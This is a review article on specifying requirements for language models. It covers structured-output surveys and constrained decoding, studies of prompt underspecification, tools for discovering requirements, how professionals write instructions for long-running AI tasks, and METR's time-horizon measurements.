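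Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *We Need Structured Output*, surveyed 51 people at a large technology company in autumn 2023. Michael Xieyang Liu is the first of the seven authors. Over half of the respondents were software engineers, and 63% had extensive experience of writing prompts. The survey screened out casual chatbot users. Respondents described 134 cases in which they wanted to constrain a model's output:

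| What they wanted | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A standard or custom format | 26.1% | Meeting notes in Markdown |
| A choice from a fixed list | 23.9% | Marking answers right, wrong or uncertain |
| Valid JSON | 16.4% | A quiz question with named fields for the answers |
| A particular length | 16.4% | A video title of at most 100 characters |
| No unwanted terms or items | 8.2% | No personal information |
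| Only true or supported statements | 8.2% | A summary without opinions |
| A style or tone | 6.7% | No technical jargon |
| A particular code grammar or context | 4.5% | One dialect of a database language |
| Nothing beyond the instructions | 4.5% | Adding debug statements but changing no other code |
| Particular terms or content | 2.2% | An email that thanks a manager |
| A particular topic | 2.2% | Only clothing in response to "fall jackets" |

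JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, with a name for each value. Some cases fall into more than one category. The authors call the first four low-level constraints and the others high-level. Most respondents wanted the model to follow their constraints exactly, except those on length and style, where an approximate match was enough.

Guaranteed output formats appealed to developers mainly because they would reduce trial and error. They described testing many versions of a prompt, requesting several answers until one had the right format, and writing extra code to repair the output. One developer thought guaranteed formats could save "dozens of hours of work per week". Developers also wanted to switch to a newer model without rewriting their prompts.

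The respondents expected end users to benefit too, because answers would fit on the screen, look consistent and contain fewer errors or private details. The survey didn't ask end users, so these were professionals' opinions about what end users want.

#### Buttons or written instructions?

Respondents generally preferred graphical controls for low-level constraints and written instructions for high-level ones. One thought a model was more likely to obey a setting for true-or-false output than a typed request for a yes or no. Another preferred pressing a "JSON" button to typing the same instruction in several prompts, and a third found it easier to try different numbers with a slider. Controls can also show beginners what options exist. But it's hard to design a button for "respond in a cheerful manner", and a complicated request could require a confusing number of menus.

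The survey recorded only what people said they preferred, but a later experiment observed how people worked. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people, mostly data journalists, a map-making program that accepted both graphical edits and written requests. Participants made only 6.14% of their edits by writing, mainly to automate repetitive changes or when they couldn't find the right control. This supports the case for graphical controls, though maps are unusually well suited to them because users can see and adjust each layer directly.

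#### ConstraintMaker

Liu and colleagues used the survey to build a prototype called ConstraintMaker. The user writes the task as a prompt and sets the format separately with graphical controls. For a video game character, the user might prompt for a name, an age, the names of three children and whether the player can control the character, then select "JSON object" and define a field for each. Other controls produce lists or restrict the answer to a set of choices, and users can combine the controls.

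ConstraintMaker converts these settings into a regular expression, a pattern that describes which sequences of characters are allowed. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the software blocks any token that would break the pattern, a technique called constrained decoding. For example, if the permitted labels are "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral", a model that has written "Ne" can only complete "Negative" or "Neutral".

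Five experts in writing prompts tried ConstraintMaker in informal sessions of about half an hour. They liked keeping the task separate from the format and thought they could reuse the same constraints with other prompts. The regular expression distracted less technical users, so the team added a button to hide it, but others wanted to edit it directly. Participants also asked the tool to suggest constraints based on the prompt, because setting them up by hand was cumbersome. These sessions helped improve the design, but they don't show whether the tool saves time or whether casual users could use it.

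### What can current models guarantee?

Much of what the survey respondents wanted is now standard, including a way for developers to specify the format separately from the prompt. OpenAI introduced structured outputs for developers in August 2024 and Anthropic did so in December 2025, according to the references in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). Red Hat (2025) describes similar support in vLLM, a program for running language models. vLLM can enforce anything from a list of choices to a full JSON schema, which sets out the fields an answer must contain and the type of value in each.

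These features guarantee the form of an answer but not that it is right. In the map-making program, Ziegler and colleagues used OpenAI's structured outputs with GPT-5 to ensure that every colour was a valid six-character code and every edit referred to an existing layer. GPT-5 could still edit the wrong layer or use a colour the user disliked. These features also can't enforce most of the high-level constraints in the survey, such as sticking to the facts or using a cheerful tone.

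Enforcing a format can also make answers worse, possibly because a strict format leaves the model no room to work through a problem before answering. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) examines the trade-off between following the format and answering correctly in small models. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes using a draft to guide the constrained answer.

A badly chosen format can also hide uncertainty. If the only allowed labels are "right" and "wrong", the model has to pick one even when a student's answer is too vague to mark. The survey respondent who wanted to grade student answers avoided this by including "uncertain" as a third option.

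## What happens when requirements are left out, and how do people specify hours of AI work?

Format controls and restated code only help with requirements the user has thought of. People leave requirements out of their prompts, often without noticing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this underspecification and measures how models respond to it. Liu is fourth of the six authors.

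Their main example is a travel assistant. The developer's prompt sets a friendly tone and rules out handling bookings, but doesn't mention visas. If the assistant plans a week in China without a visa reminder, it has followed the prompt, but the traveller may not get into the country. Someone chatting with a model can ask about visas, but a developer has to write one prompt that works for many different conversations.

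### How often do models fill the gaps?

The team chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, possible failures GPT-4o suggested, and flaws it found in smaller models' answers. They included a requirement only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important.

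Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements. The team rotated the ten so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. They could then compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. Python scripts and an LLM checked the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of the judgements in a sample.

When a requirement was left out, models met it about 23 percentage points less often on average. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The 41.1% figure understates how often models met unstated requirements, because it counts only cases above that 98% threshold. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met unstated requirements 59.5% of the time but passed the threshold in only 25.1% of cases.

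Models were best at guessing requirements about format, where they met the standard in 70.7% of cases. They met it in only 22.9% of cases for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as a warning about bad weather. Developers are also most likely to forget conditional requirements.

A model that meets an unstated requirement may stop doing so when the model is updated or the rest of the prompt changes. The team found that between successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim. When the rest of the prompt changed, results for unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as those for stated ones.

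Developers would struggle to catch these failures by reading a few answers. Suppose a requirement is relevant to a fraction *r* of requests, the model violates it in a fraction *v* of those, and the developer notices a fraction *d* of the violations. To have a 95% chance of spotting the problem, the developer has to read

*N = log(0.05) / log(1 − r·v·d)*

answers. If one trip in five needs a visa, the model forgets to mention it half the time and the developer notices every omission, then *r·v·d* = 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 and *N* is about 29. The developer would have to repeat this after every change to the model or the prompt.

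### Why not state everything?

Models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated them one at a time. When the prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3's fell to 79.7%.

Some requirements conflict. Models were much less likely to give an explanation that a beginner could follow if the prompt also asked them to describe error handling or software libraries. Other requirements were met less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81% with the longer prompts, which the researchers attribute to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

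They tried two ways of improving the 19-requirement prompts automatically. The first has an LLM rewrite the prompt repeatedly, using feedback on how well the model meets each requirement. The second chooses which requirements to state. It represents a prompt as a list, *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), where *r*ᵢ is 1 if the prompt states requirement *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and looks for the list that maximises *f(r)*, the average rate at which the model meets the requirements. Twenty requirements allow over a million combinations, so the software tries only nine, using the earlier results to choose the later ones.

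The first method raised accuracy by 5.8 points and the second by 3.8. The second also shortened the prompts by over 40%, mostly by dropping requirements the model would meet anyway. The accuracy gains varied by task and were less than one point for travel advice. On the code task, an existing optimiser without the detailed feedback came within 0.2 points of the first method when the researchers let it spend as much money, though it took 2.8 times as long.

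Both methods need a list of requirements and a way to check each one. They can help a developer decide whether to mention visas, but only after someone has thought of them.

### Do newer models infer more?

Yang and colleagues ran their main tests on models from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest, OpenAI's o3-mini, guessed only slightly better than average, at 44.7%.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests in a simulated iPhone. In one request, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides connecting the AirPods, the model has to switch to mono sound, so that neither person misses half the audio, and correct a balance setting that favours one ear. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the model also has to press play again.

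The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, did everything required in 48.3% of scenarios and met 72.7% of the individual criteria on average. Models commonly failed because they acted without first checking available information, such as the user's calendar.

This 48.3% isn't comparable with the 41.1% in the earlier study. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed, which makes low scores likely, and the models couldn't ask the user questions. The differences between models are more informative, although the selection may have affected those too. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Like the earlier results on updates, this suggests that users can't count on a new version to be better at guessing what they left out.

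An assistant may do better if it looks for the purpose of a request before it answers, as the one described in *AURA* (2026) does. For instance, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether the colleague is free. In a test of 100 such questions with GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, this step modestly raised the score for meeting the unstated need, from 0.733 to 0.804 out of 1.

### Helping users discover their own requirements

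Even a model that is excellent at guessing can't know a preference the user hasn't formed yet. *Gensors* (Liu et al., 2025) studies this problem with camera sensors that people define in plain language, such as "tell me if my toddler might damage something". Liu and Petridis, the first two of the paper's seven authors, contributed equally.

Gensors splits the request into yes-or-no criteria and uses Google's Gemini to check each one against the camera feed. Users can write criteria themselves, ask for four suggestions at a time, or show the system contrasting pictures and have it propose criteria that distinguish them. They can also test each criterion separately, and the system suggests difficult cases to try.

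Twelve employees of the authors' institution each built two sensors at home, one for a cluttered desk and one for dangers to a toddler, using Gensors for one and a plain prompt editor for the other. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ability to think through and communicate their requirements at 6.4 with Gensors and 4.2 with the editor. They also felt more in control with Gensors and thought they understood the model better.

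Many participants hadn't thought of uncovered electrical outlets until Gensors suggested them. But one worried that the suggestions were "too easy to say yes to" and could stop people thinking about what they wanted. The researchers didn't measure whether the finished sensors were more accurate, so the study is stronger evidence that Gensors helps people find requirements than that it helps them build better sensors.

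### Writing for a colleague and for an AI

A long-horizon task is one that an AI works on alone for many minutes or hours. Someone who assigns one has to think of requirements in advance, like the developer of the travel assistant. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis and colleagues asked 16 professionals to write instructions for such tasks. All worked at the authors' institution, mostly as software engineers and researchers, and were experienced users of AI research tools or coding assistants.

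Each participant imagined managing a new team member and chose a complex project that would take a few months. They spent 20 minutes describing it for a human colleague and 20 minutes for an AI, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers described the AI as competent, based on the latest models (then Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5), and able to search the web, write documents, and write and run code. They then interviewed the participants about the differences.

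Both versions usually covered the project's purpose, goals and milestones, but the AI versions averaged 346 words and the human ones 175. All 16 AI versions prescribed particular outputs, eight named the sources to use and seven set required check-ins.

One participant, a designer, wanted a review of San Francisco's building rules before renovating his home. The request he wrote for an AI included everything in the one he wrote for a person, but also listed where to look, including the building department, the planning department and social media posts by people who had renovated recently. He said he wouldn't hire a person who didn't already know to go to the planning department.

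A researcher planned a literature review on how technology can harm disabled people. She gave her colleague a few broad steps and invited them to arrange regular meetings, but she gave the AI 15 instructions that it "must follow strictly". For example, it had to wait for her approval before searching for articles and raise any unclear cases after every five to ten articles it classified.

Petridis and colleagues compare the human versions to a compass, which gives a direction and leaves the route open, and the AI versions to railway tracks. They trace the difference to four contrasts in how participants saw AI and people:

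| | AI | Human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Follows the letter of an instruction | Works out what the project really needs |
| Drive | Keeps going until it has produced something | Needs motivation and a sense of ownership |
| Knowledge | Knows a great deal but may misapply it | Has expertise that someone has already vetted |
| Capacity | Almost unlimited and nearly free | Has limited time and attention |

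One engineer feared that an AI told to "use a database" would show poor judgement and choose a powerful database that was very hard to maintain. He expected a colleague to realise that a simpler one would do.

Several participants worried that an AI would "steamroll" ahead after a wrong turn. One asked the AI for a daily report on what it had learned, where it was stuck and whether its thinking had changed. He also told it to explore freely the rest of the time, which no one thought necessary to tell a colleague. Participants wrote more about why the project was exciting when the instructions were for a person, because they thought people work better when they care about the result.

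The contrast in capacity has less to do with distrust. Participants would hand an AI thousands of files, which they thought would overwhelm or even insult a person. One planned to have several pairs of AI agents compete to produce the result she liked best. Petridis and colleagues note that working at a large technology company, where employees rarely see the cost of computing, probably encouraged this attitude. Some of the extra length also reflects politeness towards colleagues, so it doesn't measure distrust of AI alone.

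#### The partner they wanted

Participants wanted an AI to question a vague or mistaken plan before starting and to help them work out what they were after. They also wanted it to remember the project as it developed and to let them correct its course often. One compared today's long tasks to steering a Mars rover, where a command takes 18 minutes to arrive and you may already have pushed the wrong button. But they didn't simply want an AI that behaved like a colleague, because they also liked being able to give it blunt orders and piles of unsorted material without having to motivate or thank it.

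The authors make three proposals, which they illustrate with an AI that writes literature reviews:

- **Rough drafts.** The AI first produces an outline, or one finished paragraph, so that the user can judge the scope or tone. Many people find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it.
- **Test runs.** The AI completes the whole job with only a few papers. The user might discover that it can't open an important database, or that it skips a step, and correct the instructions before the full run.
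- **Agreed check-ins.** The AI and the user decide beforehand which milestones and uncertainties justify an interruption. If the AI is unsure whether to include unpublished papers, it could prepare a version of the review with them and another without, so that the user can compare the two.

The researchers didn't build or test any of these. Test runs look the most promising for dealing with underspecification, because they can expose requirements that both the user and the AI missed. A small run can still miss rare problems, for the same reason that a developer has to read 29 answers to catch a missing visa reminder.

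Check-ins are only useful if the user can quickly understand what the AI has been doing. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for watching and redirecting several long-running agents at once. In a controlled study, people using it found key information in the agents' records 38% faster. The result suggests better displays can make supervision less tiresome, but it doesn't show when an AI should interrupt the user.

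### Does AI need such detailed instructions?

Petridis and colleagues never gave the specifications to an AI or a human colleague. Their study is good evidence of what experienced users believe AI needs, but it can't show whether the railway-track specifications produce better work. A direct test would run both versions on the same model and have the participants judge the results without knowing which version produced each one.

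The results from *What Prompts Don't Say* partly support these users. Models often missed unstated requirements, especially conditional ones. But adding instructions made models worse at following each of them, and people weren't good at choosing what to include. When requirements from developers' existing prompts were left out, models still met them almost perfectly in 65.2% of cases. These were short tasks with older models, so the same may not hold for a project specification, but a longer specification isn't automatically safer.

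The comparison with colleagues is also a little unfair to the AI. A new team member would ask questions over the following months, and several human versions explicitly invited this, so some of the detail missing from their 175 words would presumably reach the colleague later. Many participants, by contrast, expected the AI to begin work at once and keep going.

Petridis and colleagues expect some of the step-by-step detail to become unnecessary as AI gets better at inferring what people mean. They also suggest that individual users may loosen their instructions as successful drafts and test runs build trust. Models have improved a great deal since the participants wrote their specifications. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are progressing fast on abilities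 that matter for AI research, and warn that this progress is getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon.

To calculate a time horizon, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have a model attempt the same tasks. The horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon fails about half the tasks that take people ten hours, which is a good reason to keep some check-ins. It might finish such a task much faster than a person would, and the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unsupervised. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months.

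The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that different assumptions hardly changed the rate of growth but did change the horizons. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of ten hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

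However, participants were most worried about judgement, and METR found models weaker at tasks that require it than at coding. Newsroom America reports that in one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A more capable AI should make some of the railway tracks unnecessary. The designer probably won't need to direct it to the planning department, and the engineer may not need to warn it off a complicated database. But the researcher might reasonably want to keep approving the search criteria however good the AI becomes, because they determine which harms and which articles her review covers.
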